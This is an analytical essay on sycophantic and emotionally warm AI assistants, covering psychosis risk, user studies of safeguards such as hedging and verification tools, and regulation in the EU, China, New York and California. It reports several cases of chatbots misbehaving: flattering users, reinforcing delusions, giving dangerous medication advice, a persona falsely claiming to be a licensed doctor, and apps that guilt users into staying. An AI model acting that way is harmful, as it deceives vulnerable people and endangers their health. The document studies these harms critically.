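The psychiatrists Treuer and Incze (2026) argue in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* that intensive chatbot use may reinforce false beliefs in people who are already vulnerable and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. A friend who hears that the neighbours are sending coded signals will usually express doubt or change the subject, but a sycophantic chatbot might help to decode the signals, at any hour and for as long as the user likes. Their hypothesis is plausible, but Treuer and Incze base it on clinical observations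 and theory rather than a trial.

A company deciding what to prevent can learn from a well-documented case that harm can happen in a particular way, but not how common that harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

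Those numbers need to be compared with how many people would have become ill anyway. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year, which is close to published estimates. Among 800 million users there would be about 200,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those people would have talked to a chatbot about their beliefs. Newspapers could therefore report many true stories of this kind even if chatbots had caused none of the illnesses. Chatbots could also cause thousands of extra cases a year without noticeably changing the total.

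Complete, dated conversation logs would help to distinguish these possibilities. If a user had described the coded signals at length before the chatbot mentioned them, the belief probably began elsewhere, though the chatbot could still have strengthened it. Researchers could compare the user's messages before and after the chatbot agreed, and compare people who became ill with similar users who did not. Neither comparison would separate the effect of agreement from that of friendliness. Testing whether the friendly tone added to the harm would require an experiment in which the chatbot agreed just as much but in a plain tone, and it would be unethical to run that on people who are losing touch with reality.

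## Safeguards in design and how well they have worked

Developers can try to prevent harm by changing an assistant's manner, telling users more about what it is, helping them check its answers, having it indicate when an answer is uncertain, slowing users down, limiting their dependence on it or teaching them how it fails. These measures matter most when training against sycophancy and error has not worked. Researchers have tested several of them, mostly on healthy adults and often only by questionnaire.

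### One answer, rewritten

Take the 79-year-old woman with a headache, who has asthma and takes a blood thinner. The warm but wrong reply from her speaker might have been: "Oh, you poor thing, headaches are miserable! Ibuprofen should sort that out. Take two with a little food and have a nice rest." A safer reply could be just as kind:

> "I'm sorry your head hurts. Please don't take ibuprofen. You're on a blood thinner, and the two together can cause serious bleeding. You'll find a warning about this on the packet. If the pain came on suddenly or you've had a fall, call 911 now. Otherwise, your pharmacist can tell you which painkiller is safe. Shall I call them?"

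The reply offers sympathy in one short sentence, then gives an instruction that is hard to misunderstand. The source is a packet in her medicine cabinet, which she can check without a screen. The last sentence is included because a headache in someone on a blood thinner can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. If the assistant had already recommended ibuprofen, it should begin by telling her that its earlier advice was wrong.

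The assistant can give this reply only if it has information about her asthma and her blood thinner. Otherwise it should ask what else she takes before recommending anything. If the model has wrongly learned that the two drugs are safe together, improving its manner won't correct the answer. She would then need a safeguard that works even when the model doesn't detect its own mistake.

### Changing the tone

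A developer could apply Mathur and colleagues' distinction between evidence and delivery as a safeguard by letting the woman choose a chatty or brisk voice while holding the evidence to the same standard in both.

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot with eight personality sliders, including decency, vibrancy and subservience. Sixty people aged 19 to 58 adjusted it while discussing a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project. They valued the control, but also saw the chatbot as more human-like and reported trusting it more. The sliders didn't make its answers more reliable, so some of that added trust may have been over-trust.

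It also matters which qualities people can adjust. Someone who turns up "subservience" may get an assistant that corrects them less, and the people who most want agreement are the most likely to turn it up. A developer could let users adjust friendliness and length but not the assistant's readiness to disagree. Friendliness is hard to adjust on its own, though, because each slider setting became part of the model's instructions, and in the Oxford experiments instructions to be warm could change accuracy. The model could write a plain answer first, then restyle it and check that the facts haven't changed, but this would make replies slower and more expensive.

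People can resent being told plainly what to do. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine telling a chatbot that they were about to do something inadvisable, such as eat a burger and fries. A direct version told them not to eat that and to have fruit, vegetables and grains instead. A polite version asked whether they had considered a healthier meal. The direct version provoked more anger and made people less inclined to follow the advice. The polite one was the most persuasive, although people found it dull.

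These results are a reason to avoid ordering people around, but they don't show that a clear warning would fail, because the direct chatbot gave commands without reasons, and its commands were about lunch, which is largely a matter of taste. A polite question like "Have you considered a different painkiller?" could leave the woman thinking that ibuprofen was fine.

Developers may also worry that people will trust an assistant less if it stops taking their side. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) provides some evidence that balance need not reduce trust. In an experiment with 83 people, a balanced chatbot scored 5.49 for trust, no lower than one that reinforced their opinions (5.17). A chatbot that opposed their opinions scored 4.56. Balance suits questions on which reasonable people disagree, but not those with a well-established answer, such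 as whether it is safe to mix ibuprofen with a blood thinner.

### Telling users what they are dealing with

An assistant that poses as a person, or as a professional, gives people a false reason to trust it. According to ICT&Health's *The psychology of trust in health chatbots* (2026), Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company behind Character.AI in May 2026 over a persona called "Emilie". State investigators say that it claimed to be a licensed doctor with seven years' experience and gave a made-up licence number. Forbidding such claims takes little away from users, apart from some limits on role-play. But telling users that an assistant is a machine doesn't necessarily prevent attachment. Most users of Laura, the exercise adviser, came to see it as more than a computer despite its reminders that it was one.

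The way a company introduces its assistant can also affect how much people trust it. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, researchers told each participant that an AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, and then everyone talked to the same AI. People who believed that it cared about them rated it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. A welcome screen that promises a caring companion could therefore raise trust without improving the answers, and a company could remove that promise at almost no cost.

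General disclaimers have worked less well. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues had 508 people judge a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, with or without a notice that its training data was uncertain. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information, and their existing attitudes mattered more.

A notice about the particular answer might work better. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun and Wang suggest that an assistant should signal when it has adapted its answer to the user's views, and that users should be able to adjust how much it adapts. They did not test either proposal. In the nearest test, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues found that warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic assistant but not how much it influenced them.

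An assistant could go further than a label by showing the widower who quarrelled with his daughter how it would have replied if she had been the one asking. That would give him something specific to consider, although he might not welcome it.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents a related idea, a panel that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them and lets them control it. The researchers tested it on 19 people. Most had backgrounds in science or technology, and only two were over 35. Even if people like these find the panel interesting, it could easily confuse someone who already struggles with the main screen.

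### Tools for checking

People do much less of their own searching once they have an AI's answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked people difficult yes-or-no medical questions, with or without a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. People without the AI said they had used their own web search for an estimated 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who had it. Those without the AI were also right more often, 74% of the time against 64%.

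A verification tool tries to restore the habit of checking by putting evidence one click away. Liao and Sundar ran an experiment with false health advice in which one group saw only a small warning icon, one had an optional button for checking the answer, one had to click a button before continuing, and one had nothing. McVerry reports that the icon alone wasn't enough, and that trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it.

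Comparing people who clicked with people who didn't probably overstates the tool's benefit, because the clickers may already have been more suspicious. Suppose that half of users click, that clicking exposes every error, and that users would otherwise accept 60% of wrong answers. If clickers and non-clickers are equally trusting, the tool cuts the acceptance of errors from 60% to 30%. But if the clickers would have accepted only 40% and the others 80%, acceptance falls only to 40%. The required button gives a fairer test because the users who had to click it were chosen at random.

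In Yazan and colleagues' six-question quiz, most participants consulted ordinary websites for either every question or none. This suggests that checking may be mostly a habit, in which case an optional button for checking answers would mainly serve people who would have checked anyway. A required check would reach the rest, but it would add a step for everyone on every answer, including the many that are right. A sensible compromise would be to require it only for questions about subjects such as medicines and money.

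Checking also has to lead people to the right answer. In the quiz, Yazan and colleagues found that consulting another AI predicted higher accuracy but searching the web did not. People chose their own sources, so this doesn't prove that a second chatbot helps. Two chatbots trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

Surveys make people seem more careful than they are. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. But in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people claimed to have read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers and clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

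Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, who gave some reasons for not checking a chatbot's claims. One said that she would skip checking if she was in a rush, and others had followed links from chatbots to pages that didn't exist. The interviewees preferred short extracts from a source, shown beside the claim they supported, because these took less effort to check. A voice assistant can't show extracts, so it would have to name a source that the user could reach, such as a medicine packet or a pharmacist.

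### Admitting doubt

An assistant can also warn people that it may be wrong. Kim and colleagues had their AI search engine begin half of its answers with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". People who saw these hedges agreed with the AI on 75% of questions, compared with 81% among people who saw none. Their accuracy was also higher, at 73% compared with 64%.

Because every question had two possible answers and the AI was right half the time, these figures also give a rough idea of which answers people rejected:

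share of right answers accepted ≈ accuracy + agreement − 50%

share of wrong answers accepted ≈ agreement − accuracy + 50%

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 95% | 67% | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 98% | 52% | 1.9 | −1.0 |

The results in the table are approximate because the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model. They suggest that the hedges made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more wary of all answers. This is surprising at first, because the researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was right. The most likely explanation is that the hedges prompted people to check the answers. Participants relied on their own web searches more often when the AI sounded unsure, and several said the hedging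 had led them to look at the links.

If so, hedges will help least where people can't check. The user with the warm assistant described earlier accepted 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so she was right 84% of the time with an assistant that was right 80% of the time. If she can't look anything up, and the only effect of a hedge is to make her 20 percentage points less likely to accept an answer, then hedging half of the answers at random lowers her accuracy to 78%. Hedging 80% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones raises it to 85.6%. The benefit to her depends on whether the model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and language models are often overconfident.

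The wording of a hedge matters, though it isn't clear exactly how. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems", had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy than first-person hedges, and those effects were not statistically significant. But the difference between the two wordings wasn't significant either, so the experiment is better evidence for hedging than for using the word "I". First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Their willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. This gives companies that track usage a reason to leave first-person hedges out.

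*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many more phrases. People relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". They relied on the fairly neutral "I would answer it's" 68% of the time. Near-synonyms such as "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" produced quite different behaviour, so a developer can't assume that people will hear the degree of doubt it intends.

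Longer answers can undo some of the benefit of hedging. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A warm assistant that surrounds a hedge with encouragement and background could therefore sound more certain than a terse one.

Showing an AI's uncertainty in more detail has not clearly worked better than a simple phrase expressing doubt. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, and some saw doubtful words highlighted in red. The highlights made people agree with the AI more, and the step scores made them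 check less for themselves. None of the three reliably improved accuracy.

Highlighting uncertain words may backfire because the unmarked words look approved. The highlights were also based on the wrong measure, the probability the model gave to each word. A model can give "tablet" and "pill" similar probabilities even when it gives one dose a probability close to 1.

Confidence percentages also confuse some people. Some of those interviewed by Warren and colleagues thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. The team then showed 5,151 American adults an example of a chatbot's answer on gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various indicators of confidence and sources or with none.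 The indicators had small effects on people's first impressions, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The small size of the initial effects is a greater concern than their disappearance, because nobody tells people at home whether an answer is right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

Microsoft has adopted first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I am 60% confident that", in its design guidance. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with the product's intended users.

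### Deliberate friction

Other safeguards slow people down. An assistant could ask for the user's own answer before giving its own, or question their reasoning as a tutor would. This is meant to make people compare their view with the assistant's instead of simply adopting it. It makes more sense for a doctor reading a scan than for a patient with no view to offer, and someone with memory loss could find it humiliating. A question that gathers missing facts, such as "What other medicines do you take?", suits that person better, because it takes a few seconds and might change the assistant's answer.

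Encouraging people to test a chatbot for themselves can increase their trust in it, even when the aim is to teach caution. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 Americans to look for problematic, questionable or unfair replies from a chatbot. Over 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the faults they expected. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found faults. People who trusted it more at the start flagged fewer problems.

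The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that many participants tested the chatbot themselves with trick questions and took a clean result as proof of reliability. A few questions can't prove this, because a chatbot that gets one in 20 answers wrong will still pass a ten-question test about 60% of the time. Participants also tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism, and were poorly equipped to notice subtle ones.

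Trust also rose among people who found a fault, so failing to find one can't fully explain the increase. Simply using a fluent and helpful chatbot may have impressed them. A comparison group that chatted without looking for faults would show how much of the increase came from looking for them. Whatever the cause, the study is good evidence against relying on users to discover an assistant's limits by themselves.

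The university's article suggests that future systems might make people think by deliberately breaking their warm tone, or by altering their output so that users have to verify it. This idea is untested. A sudden change of tone could catch the attention of someone about to take the wrong tablet, but it could also frighten a person with dementia, who might not understand why a friendly voice had turned cold. Altering the output is riskier still, because anyone who didn't check it would be left with the altered version. The rewritten reply about ibuprofen achieves some of the same effect more gently by moving from sympathy to a plain instruction.

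### Limits on dependence

Measures against dependence are harder to test because a trial would have to last for months. The simplest measure is a reminder to take a break, which OpenAI added to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. It could help someone who has lost track of time, but not someone who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes every evening instead of ringing a friend. It may also make someone in distress at three in the morning feel dismissed. A proper trial would randomly assign reminders among people who already use a companion chatbot heavily, then record whether they could cut down and saw more of other people.

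Developers can also stop encouraging dependence, for example by no longer making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. This gives up some conversation time, but users lose nothing of value. The code of ethics for ElliQ, a companion robot, includes a similar commitment.

Referring users to other people has the same aim. An offer to ring the user's daughter or pharmacist is more useful than a general suggestion to talk to someone. But an assistant can also refer users elsewhere instead of helping them, as when a model tested by Shi and colleagues answered medical questions with the contact details of a crisis service. A user who has nobody to ring may also find the suggestion painful.

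Involving a caregiver gives users more protection but less privacy. Suppose an assistant alerts a relative whenever a conversation seems dangerous, and that 1 conversation in 100 really is. If it catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will send about six alerts for every 100 conversations, and only about 15% of them will be justified. The others would expose private conversations about health, money or family for no reason. The user might then stop confiding in the assistant, and the alerts would no longer protect them. Some older people also need to talk about the relative who gets the alerts, for example because that relative is taking their money.

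Sharing less would reduce these drawbacks. A daughter could keep her mother's list of medicines up to date without being able to read her conversations. The mother could decide, while she is well, which events should trigger a call and who should receive it. That arrangement would need regular review, because someone whose memory is failing may forget that she agreed to it.

### Teaching people how assistants fail

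The evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about AI helps people doubt it at the right moments. Among people who got a wrong answer from the chatbot in the six-question quiz, those with higher chatbot literacy did better. But in the flood-budget experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that people who rated their own AI literacy higher relied more on the assistant, even though they trusted its competence less.

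The two results may not conflict. The quiz had right answers, so people could use what they knew to catch mistakes, whereas the flood budget had no right answer, so siding with the assistant against the experts wasn't necessarily an error. Self-rated literacy may also measure confidence or frequent use as much as knowledge. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could know that it makes mistakes and still follow it out of habit.

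Neither experiment included any teaching. People with high literacy may differ from others in education or in how much they enjoy checking facts, and a short course would change neither. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real, discussed them with an AI and then judged new items alone. The AI's help improved their judgements by an average of 21% during the sessions, but by the fourth week their unaided performance had fallen by 15.3%. Fatigue could explain some of the decline, but the study suggests that people can come to depend on a tool that checks facts for them, so a course should test them without it.

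### Tests with older and vulnerable people

Most of these trials provide little evidence about the people the safeguards are meant to protect. Warren and colleagues drew on interviews with people aged 16 to 29 to design their confidence indicators. Their large experiment included adults up to age 89, but only those who already used AI at least monthly. Kim and colleagues recruited from an online work platform and mostly sought workers with excellent records, which would favour careful readers.

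The best test with older people comes from China. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues showed 200 adults aged 60 and over screenshots of an AI's answers to two questions, one about travel or services and one about poor sleep. Half of them also saw source labels and a short note saying that the answer might be incomplete and was worth checking with authoritative sources or a professional.

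| | Ordinary screen | With labels and note |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1 to 7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Opened the source information | 27% | 42% |

The extra cues made people somewhat more inclined to check and slightly less trusting, without making the screen harder to understand or use. They did not detectably reduce people's intention to rely on the answer. The difference in opening the source information was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for education and other traits. In the group with the cues, 30% had been to college, compared with 14% of the other group.

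Most importantly, the answers contained no errors, so the experiment can't show whether the cues would have helped anyone catch one. The source labels were also generic, such as "authoritative source A", and did not refer to real documents. People who find such labels reassuring could trust a wrong answer more. A real product would need real sources that older users could open and understand.

The participants were 68 years old on average and rated their health as fair to good. Yu and colleagues did not test them for cognitive impairment or select them for loneliness. About a third completed the survey with help from a relative or an interviewer, who could read the labels and the note aloud. Someone using an assistant alone would have to notice the warning without that help.

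## What laws and company policies require

Most of these safeguards are voluntary. The main binding rules on dependence and vulnerable users come from the European Union, New York, California and China, and all took effect after the start of 2025. Most require companies to tell users they are dealing with a machine, or to respond when someone mentions suicide. Only China's rules directly restrict excessive agreement, and none limits warmth itself.

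| | In force since | Whom it protects | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | 2 February 2025 | People vulnerable because of age, disability, or social or economic situation | Not to exploit the vulnerability in a way that distorts behaviour and causes significant harm | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| New York | 5 November 2025 | All users of AI companions | Regular notices that the companion isn't human; a suicide protocol | Up to $15,000 a day |
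| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users of companion chatbots, with more for minors | A notice if a reasonable person would be misled; a suicide protocol; break reminders for minors | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| China | 15 July 2026 | All users of emotional AI services, with more for minors and older people | Not to induce dependence through excessive agreement; reminders every two hours | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or closure of the service |

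### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act prohibits selling or using an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The exploitation must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *The AI Act explained*, a guide by the law firm Holla, stresses that a practice must meet every condition to be banned. A version proposed during the negotiations also covered personality traits, but lawmakers left these out, so the ban does not protect someone merely for having a trusting nature.

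To apply the test to the 79-year-old woman with the headache, suppose her assistant is friendly to everyone and she trusts it too much because she has few other people to talk to. She takes the ibuprofen it recommends and has a serious bleed.

The harm is the easiest part to prove, and her vulnerability is harder. The Act lists age, but at 79 she may be perfectly capable of judging advice. Her isolation makes her susceptible, but a regulator might not accept it as a "specific social or economic situation" because people of any age or income can be isolated.

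Exploitation would be even harder to prove. Holla's example is a company that singles out elderly people by offering them more expensive insurance because of their reduced cognitive abilities, whereas the assistant here would have been just as friendly to a student. The case would be much stronger if internal records showed that the company knew isolated older users responded more to warmth and had adjusted the assistant to exploit this.

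The Act covers effects as well as aims, so nobody has to prove that the company meant to distort her behaviour, but someone would have to show that the friendly manner changed what she did. If warmth affected medical advice as much as it seemed to affect answers in the six-question quiz by Yazan and colleagues, about two-thirds of those who accepted a wrong answer from a warm assistant would have accepted it from a plain one too. That would weaken a lawsuit in which she had to show that warmth more likely than not caused her injury. A regulator might do better by arguing that the manner was reasonably likely to harm some users, without proving that it had harmed her.

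The company could also argue that the wrong answer, rather than the kind voice, caused her harm. On these facts, the ban probably wouldn't apply. It would fit much better with a companion app that identified lonely users over 75 and made them feel guilty for leaving until they bought a subscription.

Two of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, link vulnerability to dependence on public benefits and on the decisions of migration authorities (Oxford University Press blog, 2024). Neither concerns dependence on the AI system itself.

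Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has separately required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The recitals advise providers to consider the needs of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them. Disclosure could help someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person, but the woman with the headache probably knew that her speaker was a machine.

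### China's rules on agreement and dependence

China's rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, asked whether the draft covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the final version excludes services such as customer support, question answering and work assistants if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. It is still hard to tell whether the rules cover a general assistant that a widow uses for comfort every evening.

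Article 8 prohibits providers from catering to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. This is the closest of the rules to a ban on sycophancy, but like the EU's test, it has several conditions. It may not cover someone who becomes very dependent but has no close relationships left to damage. Article 10 avoids this problem by prohibiting certain aims, including replacing social contact and inducing dependence. A regulator would still have to prove the aim, which would be difficult because few companies would put it in writing.

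Providers must also let users leave as soon as they ask, which should rule out the guilt-inducing goodbyes that some companion apps use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI. Providers must also remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins lists this reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation (2026) it applies to all users.

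A separate article on older people requires providers to guide them in healthy use, display safety warnings prominently and respond promptly when they ask for help. In the draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) also proposed banning services that simulate an older user's relatives and having providers collect emergency contacts from minors and older people. The final version drops the ban and directs providers to ask users of every age for a guardian or emergency contact. It also encourages companies to develop companions for older people, the same kind of product it regulates.

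The fines are too small to worry a large company, but regulators can also summon a provider's executives or order it to stop the service. They were already summoning executives before these rules existed. In June 2025, they summoned the company behind the companion app Zhumengdao after reports that the app had induced a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrist, according to Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services*.

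### New York and California

New York's law covers AI companions that remember their users, raise emotional subjects unprompted and sustain personal conversations. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

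California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to tell adults that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. This is a poor standard for someone with dementia, who may mistake a chatbot for a person when most people would not. The law also requires break reminders every three hours, but only for users the operator knows are minors. It has no provisions specific to older people or cognitive impairment.

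How warmly a speaker talks could affect whether this law covers it. The law exempts a stand-alone voice assistant, but only if the device doesn't sustain a relationship across conversations or give replies likely to stir the user's emotions. A manufacturer that made a plain speaker warmer could therefore lose the exemption. Even without the exemption, the speaker would count as a companion chatbot only if it could meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Crowell's *New Calif. chatbot bill may make AI assistants into liabilities*, written before the bill became law, warned that even financial and educational chatbots might meet that definition. If the law applied to the woman's speaker, the manufacturer would need a suicide protocol and perhaps a notice that the speaker isn't human, but neither would have stopped it from recommending ibuprofen.

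In September 2026, California adopted a second law, *Senate Bill No. 1119* (California Legislature, 2026), to protect children. It will not take effect before January 2027. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law.

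Some authorities have instead brought cases under older laws, which did not require them to prove that a friendly manner had caused harm. Italy's data-protection regulator fined the developer of Replika €5 million in 2025 for breaching privacy law. Pennsylvania's lawsuit over the Character.AI persona that posed as a doctor concerns medical licensing.

### What developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users or change their stance solely to agree with them. In October 2025, OpenAI added that its models should support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, also opposes sycophancy but accepts some emotional reliance. Its Claude models may support someone who relies on them for emotional support, while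 helping that person find support elsewhere.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. This is a sensible way to distinguish a comfort from a harmful habit, but it is hard to apply to someone whose ability to reflect is declining. The constitution also lets users change part of Claude's manner. They can ask for harsher feedback, or ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help if there are no signs of risk.

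OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies also bind businesses that build products on their models. OpenAI prohibits tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved, and Anthropic requires a qualified person to review such advice in high-risk uses. By contrast, Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to give false medical information, because no policy required them to be accurate.

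Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. By February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy, but two months later the company released a flattering GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

Governments require fairly narrow checks. From July 2027, Californian operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. A high number could mean that many users were in distress or that the detector was oversensitive. SB 1119 adds risk assessments and audits, but for children's safety. In China, providers must assess their protections for older users when they launch a service or reach 1 million registered users. Providers do these assessments themselves, and provincial regulators review them mainly on paper. Unless a company chose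 to test for it, nobody would learn from these checks whether a warm manner leads older people to accept more wrong answers.

### Named groups, everyone or user choice

Xin (2026) compares China's draft with the two American state laws and argues that the American laws let adults decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's rules are based on users' vulnerability. This contrast is useful but somewhat oversimplified, because New York requires notices for every user, including those who don't want them, and China's final rules forbid virtual partners only for minors.

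Rules for specific groups direct protection to the people most likely to need it, but lawmakers have to choose the groups. Dong and Wang criticise China for defining these groups by age alone, which overlooks people with intellectual disabilities or mental illness. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of an assistant's users are over 65, and that 15% of them are vulnerable, compared with 5% of younger users. A rule for the over-65s would cover only a quarter of the vulnerable users, and 85% of the people it covered would not need it.

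Dong and Wang would add mental condition as a criterion. Before a user could open a high-risk feature, such as a customised romantic partner, the provider would assess the user's risk, much as a broker checks whether an investment suits a client. This could identify people whom an age limit misses, but companies would have to collect very sensitive information, a danger Dong and Wang acknowledge. The proposal is also inconsistent about the role of a vulnerable user's nominated contact. Dong and Wang describe the contact as a source of advice, not a barrier to using the service, but their draft article requires the contact's consent before the provider offers emotional companionship, so a man with depression would need someone's permission to confide in a chatbot.

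The legal theorist Martha Fineman argues that vulnerability is part of every human life, not limited to particular groups. Her view supports rules that cover everyone, which would also protect people who become vulnerable suddenly, for example after a bereavement. The experiments on quarrels by Cheng and colleagues support this approach, since assistants' agreement influenced people who weren't selected for being vulnerable. But universal rules also restrict people who don't need them. An unnecessary notice is only a nuisance, but a general limit on warmth would make assistants less pleasant for everyone, including people who have little other company.

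Letting users choose the assistant's manner avoids this drawback and suits the older adults in Shahid's study, who differed in the personalities they preferred. However, many users would choose a sycophantic assistant, as most participants did when Ibrahim and colleagues gave them the choice.

Different parts of an assistant's behaviour should be handled differently. Honesty and the freedom to leave should be the same for everyone, because people who are neither old nor ill need them too. Extra duties towards named groups work best when they add help, such as a telephone line for older users, because a person who doesn't need it loses nothing. Tone can be a matter of taste. Some cases would still be painful, such as that of a woman with dementia who is calmer when her AI companion pretends to be her sister. An honesty rule would take that comfort away, and an exception would mean letting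 someone else decide that she may be deceived.
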